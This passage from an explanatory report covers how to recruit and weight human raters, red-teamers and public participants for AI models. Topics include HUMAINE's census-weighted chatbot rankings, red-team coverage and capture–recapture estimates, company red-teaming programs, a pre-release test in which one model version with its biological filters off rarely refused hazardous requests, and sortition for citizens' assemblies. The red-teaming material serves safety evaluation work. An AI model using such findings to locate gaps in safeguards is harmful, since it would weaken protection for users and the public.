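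These conditions favour weighting, because the researchers simulated the bias themselves and the trait they used to correct it was the only difference between the two types of rater. A real company would have to guess which traits matter, and might miss the forum. The researchers also drew only one version of each training set, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Copies contain no new opinions, either. By Kish's formula, the 12 labels per tweet in the adjusted set have an effective sample size of 8, slightly below the 9 original labels. Copying whole labels can also miss the target percentage. Counting each rater in A once and each in B twice would leave the 70/30 pool at 48.8 percent for X. To reach 47.5, the company would need three copies of every label from A and seven of every label from B. Weighting the loss directly is simpler, and Eckman and colleagues mention it as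 an alternative.

### HUMAINE: census weights for a ranking of chatbots

HUMAINE, a project that ranks language models by human preference, applied population weights to the preferences of real people. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain, recruited across 22 demographic groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie on five measures.

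The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties. It estimates a base score for each language model and adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics, shrinking the adjustments towards zero when there is little evidence for them. It then averages the adjustments, weighted by population shares, to get the final score. The method resembles MRP, but like basic raking it only needs the population shares for each trait separately.

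Participants' rankings differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the same age groups in Britain, it came second and tenth. A pool of young raters would therefore have ranked it much higher than an older pool. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, though, so some changes in rank reflect small differences in preference.

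Petrova and colleagues also used the share of comparisons that ended in a tie to check whether adding up separate effects was good enough. Among Americans, the combination of age and politics accounted for only 7 percent of the variation between groups. In Britain, the combination of politics and ethnicity accounted for 50 percent, although some of those groups were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, made 26 comparisons. Combining all three traits would have left nearly half the groups with fewer than 100 comparisons, so the researchers kept the simpler model.

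All three researchers work for Prolific, and the participants came from its panel, so the company has an interest in showing that its participants can represent the public. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* describes them as a "diverse, representative pool of verified participants". Others can use the released data to check the analysis, but not to find out who was missing from the panel.

Prolific criticises leaderboards where anyone can vote because they probably over-represent people who are good with technology. Its remedy is to recruit groups of raters and weight them to match the census. But a census doesn't record whether someone would join an online panel and chat with AI models for £9 an hour. A 60-year-old who joins may be more at ease with computers than most people of that age, and weighting by age counts that person more heavily. The panel also grew largely by word of mouth,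 so its older members may share other habits that no census measures. The British and American censuses don't collect data on party support, so the political shares must have come from another source.

The size of the age effect is uncertain for the same reason. If older people who avoid computers would judge chatbots differently, the true gap between age groups could be larger or smaller than HUMAINE found. The gap may also partly reflect topic, because participants chose their own and older and younger people may have talked about different things. Prolific could test the first possibility by giving a random sample of the public the same task, or by asking its participants how they use technology and comparing their answers with those in a good national survey.

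### Reporting each group separately

A weighted average still hides the difference between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) proposes Perspective-Driven Inference, a method that gives a separate estimate for each group. For the 70/30 pool, that would mean publishing 65 percent for A and 30 percent for B, without needing to know either group's share of the population.

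Small groups supply few ratings, so Mehrotra and colleagues fill the gap with ratings from a language model and use human ratings to correct them. If the model gives a set of comments an average offensiveness of 2.6, and people from one group rate a sample of them 0.8 lower than the model did, the group's estimate is 1.8. The researchers start with human raters chosen at random, learn which groups' ratings the model most often gets wrong, and collect more human ratings from those groups. They weight each human rating by one over its probability of being collected, so that the extra ratings don't distort the result.

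These weights are more trustworthy than weights for joining a pool, because the researchers set the probabilities themselves.

The test used existing ratings of how polite e-mails were and how offensive Reddit comments were. Each trial had a budget of 200 human ratings. The table shows the average error in percentage points with GPT-5.2 as the language model.

| Source of the estimate | Politeness, all ages | Politeness, 50 and over | Offensiveness, all ages | Offensiveness, 50 and over |
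|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model playing a member of the group | 7.0 | 12.9 | 19.7 | 28.4 |
| Language model, corrected by randomly chosen raters | 6.4 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Perspective-Driven Inference | 7.1 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The language model was worst at imitating people aged 50 and over, and its poor performance as a substitute for them in rating offensiveness is the clearest result in the table. The method collected more human ratings from this group (12.2 instead of 9.2 for politeness, and 25.8 instead of 21.6 for offensiveness), which made the group's estimates slightly more accurate. Estimates got worse on average across age groups, although the younger groups lost only about 2 percent of their human ratings. For offensiveness, the error for people aged 18 to 34 rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points, far more than that loss could explain. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recommend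 the method for improving estimates for particular groups, and don't present it as better overall.

The researchers used the full dataset's averages as the true values, so the test shows how well the method recovers what those raters thought, not whether they resembled other people their age. In the forum example, reporting the groups separately would still give 30 percent for group B when the true figure is 15. But the company would at least know that the two groups disagree, and could consider giving them different answers instead of training one reward model on the average.

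### Weighting by contacts and by demographics

The degree weights used in respondent-driven sampling rely on contact counts, demographic weights rely on population shares, and neither method needs the other's data. They address different problems, so a company can combine them by weighting for contacts within each group and then matching the groups to the population.

Suppose everyone in group A and all the forum members in B have 20 contacts, and everyone else in B has 5.

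| Weights | Group A's share | Forum members' share of B | Support for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Contacts only | 59% | 50% | 47.7% |
| Demographics only | 50% | 80% | 47.5% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 43.8% |
| True population | 50% | 20% | 40.0% |

Here the contact counts partly correct for the forum even though the company never recorded who used it, but only because forum members know more people. In the Ugandan study by McCreesh and colleagues, the groups recruitment had missed did not have markedly fewer contacts, and census weights worked far better than degree weights. If a company can get only one kind of information, reliable population shares are probably the better choice, provided the traits they describe are related to what it is measuring.

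### Testing for a trait nobody measured

A company can't weight for a trait it doesn't know about, but it can work out how strong such a trait would have to be to change the result. Hartman and Huang distinguish traits recorded in the sample but not in the population from traits recorded in neither.

Say the company asks its raters whether they use the forum, but has no idea how many users do. It can try every possible share f of group B. B's support for X is 10 + 25f percent, so overall support is

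0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × (10 + 25f) = 37.5 + 12.5f

| Forum members' share of group B in the population | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for X | 37.5% | 40.0% | 43.8% | 47.5% | 50.0% |

The estimate changes by up to 12.5 points, but X never gets a majority. If the company only needs to know which answer most people prefer, it needs no further analysis. Hartman and Huang applied the same test to a 2020 election poll in Michigan that might have included too many people interested in politics. The estimated result barely changed, whatever share of voters they assumed to be interested.

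If nobody recorded the trait, the company has to guess how over-represented people with the trait are in group B and how much their opinions differ from those of the rest of B. The error is half the product of these two numbers, because B is half the population.

| | Opinions differ by 10 points | By 25 points | By 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-represented by 20 points | 1 point | 2.5 points | 4 points |
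| By 40 points | 2 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| By 60 points | 3 points | 7.5 points | 12 points |

The forum corresponds to the middle of the bottom row. The weighted estimate of 47.5 percent is 2.5 points short of a tie, so a much weaker trait could make X the winner if the pool had too few people with that trait and they liked X more than the rest of B did.

Hartman and Huang's general formula works for any number of groups:

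bias = ρ × √(V_y × V_w × R² ÷ (1 − R²))

The company can calculate V_y and V_w, the variances of the ratings and of the weights. R² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that comes from the missing trait, and ρ is the correlation between the ratings and the error in the weights. In the forum example, V_y is 0.248, V_w is 0.190, R² is 0.91 and ρ is 0.11, which again gives 7.5 points. A trait weakly related to opinion can therefore still cause a large error in the result if recruitment was uneven enough.

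To sum up how fragile a result is, Hartman and Huang calculate a robustness value. This is the share of the variation in both the ideal weights and the ratings that the error in the weights would need to explain to overturn the conclusion:

robustness value = ½ × (√(a² + 4a) − a), where a = (estimate − threshold)² ÷ (V_y × V_w)

For the company, with a threshold of 50 percent, a is 0.013 and the robustness value is 0.11. The Michigan poll, which put Joe Biden about 4.6 points ahead, also had a robustness value of 0.11. A North Carolina poll that put Biden 0.4 points behind had a value of 0.01, so a very slight flaw in its weights could have changed the predicted winner.

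It is hard to know whether 11 percent is a lot. Hartman and Huang suggest leaving out each recorded trait in turn and seeing how much the estimate changes, to gauge how much a missing trait might matter. In the example, leaving out the split between A and B moves the estimate by 7 points, so a missing trait of similar strength could put the true figure anywhere from about 40 to 55 percent. This comparison is only a guide, because a missing trait can be stronger than any the company recorded, as the forum was, at 7.5 points.

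## Judging a red-team pool by the failures it can find

An unrecorded trait can move a poll's average by several points, but a red team that lacks one kind of person may never find a dangerous failure. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) explains that AI companies borrowed red-teaming from cybersecurity and the military. In both fields an attacker may need only one way in, so a failure counts even if only one member finds it.

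The measure that suits this work is failure-mode coverage, the share of a model's existing kinds of failure that the team finds. Suppose member i has a chance pᵢ of finding a particular failure, and the members work independently. The team's chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

and its expected coverage is the average of this figure over all the model's failure modes.

Say a chatbot gives dangerous advice about taking two medicines together. If each of 100 randomly chosen users has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing, they find the failure about 10 percent of the time. If each of two pharmacists has a 40 percent chance, they find it 64 percent of the time. The pharmacists are the better team for this failure, even though they don't represent the chatbot's users. But if neither of them reads Farsi, they have almost no chance of noticing a mistake in a Farsi answer, and adding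 50 pharmacists who don't read it either wouldn't change that.

### Finding a failure and judging its harm

Companies often ask the same people to provoke a bad output and to rate how bad it is. The rating is a matter of opinion, so averages and the make-up of the pool matter again. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks that crowdworkers had made on two of Anthropic's models. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to only 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

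In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) studied both red-teaming and rating at Google DeepMind. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break a particular safety rule. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The researchers aimed to have members of the targeted group carry out half of these attacks. They also compared the judgments of raters who belonged to the group with those of raters who didn't.

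Group members saw a violation in 50 percent of the hate-speech conversations, compared with 41 percent for other raters. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The paper also gives a combined rate for other raters, but it is 39 percent in one place and 30 percent in another. Neither is consistent with 41 percent on each rule, so the separate figures are safer to use.

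Attackers who belonged to the targeted group did not succeed significantly more or less often than other attackers. This is some evidence that demographic matching matters more for judging hate speech than for provoking it. But two groups can succeed equally often and still find entirely different failures. The participants also had assigned targets, which limited how much their own experience could influence what they looked for.

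### How companies find red-teamers

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 people in the United States through the crowdwork site MTurk and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. About 80 percent of the 115 who answered a demographic survey were White, about two-thirds had a degree (twice the national share), and none was under 25. Roughly 50 people made about 80 percent of the 38,961 attacks. MTurk workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, and some repeated the same request with small changes to finish more tasks quickly.

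OpenAI invited experts to red-team its language model GPT-4. It began contacting researchers and industry professionals in August 2022, and more than 50 experts took part. In the system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI acknowledges that choosing people by prior research or experience favoured those with higher education or industry careers. Participants also typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. OpenAI thought its approach probably prioritised the risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind.

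Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these testers for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the Financial Times. Most were professionals in the United States and Europe, and each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

Later in 2023, OpenAI put out an open call for a standing Red Teaming Network. It looked for people with expertise in a relevant field, but also for people from under-represented groups, people from different parts of the world and people fluent in more than one language. Members would be paid, would work under non-disclosure agreements and might work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also promised to emphasise new perspectives in later rounds of testing. An open call can bring in people the company's staff don't know, although it mostly reaches those who follow AI news or know someone who does.

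According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company was still using the network in April 2025 and had tested GPT-4o with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. That is a much wider range than GPT-4's team seems to have had, but many of the languages probably had only one or two speakers. If each speaker has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular failure, two speakers will both miss it 81 percent of the time. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists testers by name, so outsiders can look up their fields, but not who referred whom.

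Developers now also use specialist organisations. OpenAI's 2025 report mentions government AI safety institutes, the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Anthropic combines workers from data platforms with panels of specialists, according to its 2026 system card for Claude. When a developer hires an organisation, that organisation picks the people, so the developer has to ask how it found them.

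Public events are another route. One at the hacker conference DEF CON produced thousands of conversations that researchers have since analysed. Each route probably leaves its own gaps, although nobody seems to have measured them:

| Route | Who is likely to join | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | People the organiser knows or has read | Risks outside the organiser's field |
| Expert network | People with a recognised speciality | Problems in everyday use |
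| Crowdwork | People already on the platform | Failures that only a specialist would recognise |
| Bug bounty or competition | People who enjoy breaking systems | Harms that win no prize |
| Community event | Contacts of the host | Whatever the host's community doesn't encounter |

Red teamers may also be inexperienced. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including company staff, outsourced workers and people at independent testing firms. More than half had been doing this work for less than a year. The researchers found some of them by referral, so the interviewees may come from a few circles of colleagues.

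### When two teams agree because they are alike

Nobody has a complete list of a model's failures, so a company can't directly calculate its red-team pool's coverage. It might try to estimate the total number of failures by capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

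For red teams, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of failure modes that two teams find, m the number that both find, and N the unknown total. If the teams work independently and every failure is equally easy to find, the first team should have found about the same share of the second team's failures as of all failures. So m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, which gives

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose a model has 100 failure modes, and members of one professional community can see only 60 of them. The company recruits two teams from that community. Each team finds 30 failures, including 15 that both find. The formula gives a total of 30 × 30 ÷ 15 = 60 failures. Together the teams have found 30 + 30 − 15 = 45, so the company concludes that it has found 75 percent of the model's failures, when it has found 45 percent.

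The teams worked independently, and the formula correctly estimated the number of failures this community could find. The other 40 could not have appeared on either list.

The error can also grow. Suppose 15 of the 60 visible failures are so obvious that every team finds them, and each team finds a third of the other 45. Each team still finds 30, but they share 20. The error can change direction if the second team comes from another community, which can see the 40 hidden failures and 20 of the first community's 60. If each team finds half of what it can see, they share only about 5.

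| Second team | Found by both | Estimated total | Found by either | Apparent coverage | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same community | 15 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 45% |
| Same community, with some obvious failures | 20 | 45 | 40 | 89% | 40% |
| Different community | 5 | 180 | 55 | 31% | 55% |

The company would get the most reassuring estimate from the pair of teams that found the fewest failures. Referral makes this mistake more likely, because a team recruited from another team's contacts will probably miss the same failures. Friends may also tell each other what worked, which increases the overlap further.

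The result also depends on what counts as the same failure. If the company sorts failures into a few broad categories, both teams will have found nearly all the categories. The formula is still useful for estimating how many failures teams like these could find if they kept going, as long as the company doesn't treat that estimate as the number of failures in the model.

### What large red teams have missed

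A better check is to compare a team's findings with those of people who were recruited another way. Ganguli et al. did this informally when they and their colleagues tested the models. They found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the crowdworkers' 38,961 attacks. The crowdworkers had also never tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code. The researchers thought that domain experts might have tried this, but they had collected the data anonymously, so they could not test whether workers' backgrounds were related to what the workers found.

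Weidinger and colleagues made a larger comparison, using samples of conversations from their own study, Anthropic's crowdworkers and DEF CON, along with real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Software sorted the conversations into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers named the groups. The last column below adds together two of them, one mainly about advice and recommendations and the other mainly about software and image analysis.

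| Source | Conversations | Largest group | Advice, software and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 3,767 | Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.6% |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | Refusals and AI training | 0.7% |
| STAR | 3,976 | Gender and race bias | 1.3% |
| Users' complaints | 3,165 | Advice and recommendations | 43.6% |

More than two-fifths of the users' complaints were in areas that the red teams had barely tested. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because the red teams were looking for serious harms, while a user may flag an answer for being useless. Participants in STAR also could not upload documents, as some real users can, and the software may have partly sorted conversations by writing style. The comparison can't separate the effect of who took part from the effect of their instructions, but it suggests that thousands of attempts can leave large areas almost untested.

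The link between a person's background and what they can find is clearer for language. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher on GPT-4's red team, tested the model in English and Farsi. She told Murgia that it invented a higher proportion of names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. This is one tester's report without figures, but a team that read only English could not have made the comparison.

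*Anecdoctoring* (2025) argues that companies do a disproportionate amount of red teaming in English, and that this contributes to differences in safety between languages. Translating English tests isn't enough to test for disinformation, because false claims vary by culture as well as language.

Expertise matters for a similar reason. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, some crowdworkers asked for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough to judge the answers. A worker without that knowledge may report nonsense as a serious failure, or miss a detail that is correct and dangerous.

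### The case for small trusted teams

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give several reasons not to invite everyone to red-team a model, even if that would maximise coverage. Red teaming can produce information that helps people misuse a model, so the company has to control who sees it. Human testing is expensive, and as models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

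*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) provides a recent example. SecureBio, a group of biosecurity specialists, received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its public release, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. One early version, which OpenAI had supplied with its separate biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1 percent of the requests in a test of hazardous biology. Comparable versions of earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in a backup layer of protection.

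OpenAI could hardly have let a crowd test that version, and the crowd would not have known which requests mattered. A few qualified people are more useful than a demographic cross-section for finding dangers of this kind. But virologists have no particular advantage in finding bad advice about pensions or insulting answers in Farsi.

Companies also tend to find people they trust through professional contacts, so the members of a small trusted team are especially likely to come from the same network. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in research or business, which makes an invitation a valuable favour. A company can use several small teams from unrelated networks to widen its coverage, and protect its secrets by showing each team only what it needs.

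Red-teaming can also harm the people who do it, and Ahmad and colleagues are especially concerned about members of marginalised groups. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that the people a stereotype targets are the best experts on it, but that researchers have paid too little attention to the psychological effects of asking them to elicit it from a model. The results from STAR suggest a compromise for hate speech: other people do most of the eliciting, and members of the targeted group judge a limited number of the outputs. The judges would still have to read abuse, and the company might miss failures that only members of the group would think to look for.

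### What automated testing adds

Software can make far more attempts than people can, and it isn't harmed by reading the answers. However, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. OpenAI responded by rewarding the attacking model for succeeding and for differing from its own earlier attempts. AI models have become much more capable since then, so this weakness may have shrunk, but researchers still study it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed, because a rising success rate can hide the fact that the attacks are becoming less varied.

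People still influence what automated tests cover. When OpenAI built automated tests for its image generator DALL-E 3, it used red-teamers' prompts as starting examples and had GPT-4 produce more like them. If all the red-teamers overlooked a subject, such a test may omit it even with thousands of prompts.

Published datasets can pass on gaps in the same way. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people who had worked on red-team datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The interviews probably overstate the role of universities, because only 3 of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part. But of the 107 datasets and code collections the study had identified, 73 came wholly or partly from academia.

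Automation is most useful once somebody knows what to test. SecureBio's specialists had already built the test that exposed the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra, so they could run it on each new version and count the refusals.

### Why weights can't recover a missing failure

When a pool has too few Farsi speakers, reweighting can sometimes correct an average. But a red team mainly produces a list of failures, and giving more weight to the failures already on the list doesn't add any new ones.

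Suppose each Farsi speaker has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular failure, and nobody else can find it. A team with five Farsi speakers finds it 41 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Giving those five people ten times the weight doesn't change that chance. Recruiting 50 Farsi speakers would raise it to more than 99 percent.

Weights can still help with the ratings that follow, such as the average judgment of how harmful a known failure is, but they can't show how harmful an undiscovered failure would be.

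### Choosing the next recruit

The best addition to a red team is whoever is likely to find the most failures that nobody has found yet. If a recruit has a chance rⱼ of finding failure j, then

expected new failures = the sum of rⱼ over all the failures still unfound

The two teams from one community found 45 of the 100 failures, and their community can see 15 more. A third team from the same community, finding half of what it can see, would add 7.5 on average. A team from the other community could see 45 unfound failures (the 40 hidden from the first community and about 5 of the shared ones), so finding half would add 22.5. Even a less skilled team from that community would be the better choice if it found more than a sixth of what it could see.

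A company doesn't know these chances, but it can look for signs of them:

- If different members keep reporting the same failures, more people like them will probably add little. If most failures have only one finder, the same community may still have plenty to contribute.
- If users complain about subjects that the red team has rarely tried, the company can recruit people who know those subjects. STAR's comparison would have pointed to everyday advice and software.
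- If a language, profession or group of users has only one or two red-teamers, a lack of findings there is weak evidence that the model is safe.

To use these signs, the company has to record who found each failure, how that person joined and what they tried without success. It can then ask its red-teamers to refer different kinds of people, such as those who work in another field or use the chatbot in another language.

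The way a company assigns the work affects coverage too. In STAR, the researchers gave people random combinations of rules and target groups, which spread the attacks fairly evenly. This also let them detect that the model's tendency to produce hate speech and stereotypes depended on the combination of race and gender, which testing each trait separately could have missed. But Weidinger and colleagues warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under such detailed instructions. Ahmad and colleagues describe a process in which OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test and outside experts then refine or broaden them. A company could assign part of each person's time and leave the rest free for problems its staff haven't thought of.

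STAR fell short of its recruitment targets for non-binary people and for Asian and Hispanic men. Because only members of a group were supposed to judge attacks on it, attacks on those groups did not get their full share of testing. A company that misses its targets should publish the shortfall next to its results, so that readers don't mistake a short list of failures for evidence that the model is safe.

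## Judging claims of public input

A red team can do its job without being representative of the public. But a company that says the public helped write its chatbot's rules is making a claim about millions of people it never asked. Whether that claim holds depends on how the company recruited its participants.

### Four ways to gather views

An open call lets anyone respond. The United Nations invited written submissions before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, and counts 1,532 from organisations and individuals. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, civil society sent the largest share, and more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, where about three-quarters of the world's people live. News of such a call probably spreads mainly through organisations that already follow the subject, so civic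 and professional networks affect who hears of it, and interest and spare time affect who writes. The number of submissions doesn't show how common a view is, because one group may speak for thousands of members and another only for its own staff.

For a quota sample, the organiser recruits from an online panel until it has the right number of people of each age, sex or region. Networks matter earlier, when people join the panel. Prolific, for example, grew by word of mouth. People select themselves twice, first by joining the panel and then by accepting the task. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) says that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 American states. Researchers at a workshop Dai organised were unsure how this affects who takes part, though Dai thinks polls can still give a rough idea of the public mood.

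A probability sample selects people at random, so neither recruiters nor volunteers decide who is invited. Gallup, the polling company, dials random telephone numbers or draws from a national list. For in-person interviews, it samples clusters of households, and a computer picks one member of each household at random. Nobody can pass the invitation to a friend, so social networks have little influence on who takes part, but people can still refuse. Gallup's 2026 World Poll asks about AI in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft, according to Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*.

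UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* combined random dialling with quotas for age, gender and education in some countries. If interviewers fill a quota with whoever answers, they have to assume those people resemble the ones who didn't.

The fourth method, a citizens' assembly, draws its members by lottery from volunteers. The members learn about a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Landemore and Tang (2026) propose one for advanced AI in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants assemblies to be central to international AI governance.

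### How the lottery works

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes a selection process with two stages. Organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and some volunteer. An algorithm then picks the panel at random from the volunteers, within quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. The quotas are necessary because some groups, such as university graduates, accept the invitation more often than others.

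But quotas also make volunteers' chances unequal. For example, a panel of two might be chosen from 12 volunteers and have to include one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Only two kinds of panel qualify: a graduate woman with a non-graduate man, or a non-graduate woman with a graduate man. The table compares two ways of choosing between them.

| Volunteers | Number | Each one's chance if a coin toss picks the kind of panel | Each one's chance under LEXIMIN |
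|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a degree | 6 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Men without a degree | 2 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Women without a degree | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Men with a degree | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |

LEXIMIN, Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Let p be the probability of the first kind of panel. Each of the six women with a degree has a chance of p/6, and each of the four people who fit the second kind has a chance of (1 − p)/2. The lower of these chances is highest when the two are equal, at p = 3/4. The two men without a degree still have three times everyone else's chance, because every panel of the first kind includes one of them.

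Real assemblies have too many possible panels to list, so the program starts with a few. It finds the fairest lottery among them, adds the panel that would improve fairness most, and repeats until no new panel helps. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, an older algorithm had given some volunteers almost no chance of being selected. In the largest, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance from at most 0.03 percent to 2.6 percent.

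LEXIMIN doesn't limit how high a person's chance of selection can be. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) argues that this makes it vulnerable to people who misreport their traits. In the example, a man who hid his degree would double his chance to 25 percent. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) addresses the worry that organisers could influence the draw. Its algorithm uses the most random lottery the quotas allow, so organisers have no discretion beyond setting the quotas.

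None of these algorithms can select someone who didn't volunteer. A person's overall chance is

P(on the panel) = P(invited) × P(volunteers, if invited) × P(chosen, having volunteered)

and the algorithm controls only the last factor. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) tries to even out the whole product. If one person accepts 2 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the first has to be five times as likely to be chosen after volunteering. That requires a good estimate of each person's willingness, and it can't help someone who would never accept.

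Quotas replace people who decline an invitation with volunteers of the same age and education, who may think differently. Volunteers are often unusual in ideology as well as demographics, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025). If everyone who distrusts AI companies declined an invitation from one, its assembly could match the census on age and education and still include none of them.

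Networks have little influence if organisers send invitations from a complete register, but no such register exists for the whole world. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the 100-member Global Assembly on the Climate Crisis recruited locally, mostly within 200 km of selected points. According to another Participedia entry, partner organisations for the international dialogue We, the Internet recruited people in their own countries to meet demographic targets. Local partners are likely to start with the people they can reach most easily.

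### Three exercises and their claims

None of the best-known public-input exercises on AI behaviour used a probability sample or an assembly. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. In 2025, OpenAI asked people in several countries to judge answers related to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions about AI.

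| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment | Global Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited through | PureSpectrum, a survey company | Not named | Prolific |
| Participants | 1,002 | About 1,000 | 971 to 1,280 in each of seven rounds |
| Countries of residence | United States | 19 | About 55 to 65 per round |
| Who could join | Adults who had recently discussed and read about generative AI | People who could read English and met other, unspecified criteria | Members of Prolific's panel |
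| Balancing | Age, gender, income and geography; no demographic weights | None described | Quotas by region, and in some regions by sex and country |
| Claim | "representative sample of U.S. adults" | "over 1,000 people worldwide" | "a representative sample of the globe" |

### Collective Constitutional AI

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants voted on possible rules through the online platform Polis and could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying its estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85 percent support in each group (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). A rule with 95 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other would score 0.57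 and fail.

The smaller group could therefore block a rule that most participants liked. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process more democratic but still a kind of majority rule. The scoring also protects only groups that the software detects, so a few people with an unusual need could not block a rule.

The organisers' descriptions of the participants vary. Huang and colleagues write of a representative sample, but also say they want to avoid strong claims that the input represents the will of the American public. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls the participants "roughly representative". The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* refers to "a representative group of 1,000 Americans", without "roughly".

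The entry requirements are a bigger problem than the wording. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that these requirements were added because people in pilot tests without them were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the screen would cause little bias because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but many people who have heard of a product never discuss it with friends.

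Anthropic considered recruiting through its own contacts or starting referral chains in groups such as Black in AI, but chose a survey company instead. Its screen still made entry depend on people's social circles, because it excluded anyone whose friends and family never talked about AI, even if they matched the quotas.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

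About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4 percent of the world's population. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria introduced selection bias. It still says its methods bring the Spec closer to "public preferences", which is more than this sample can show. The 80 percent figure also depends on the prompts OpenAI selected and how the model interpreted the Spec.

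OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in to help keep humanity in control of AI.

### The Global Dialogues

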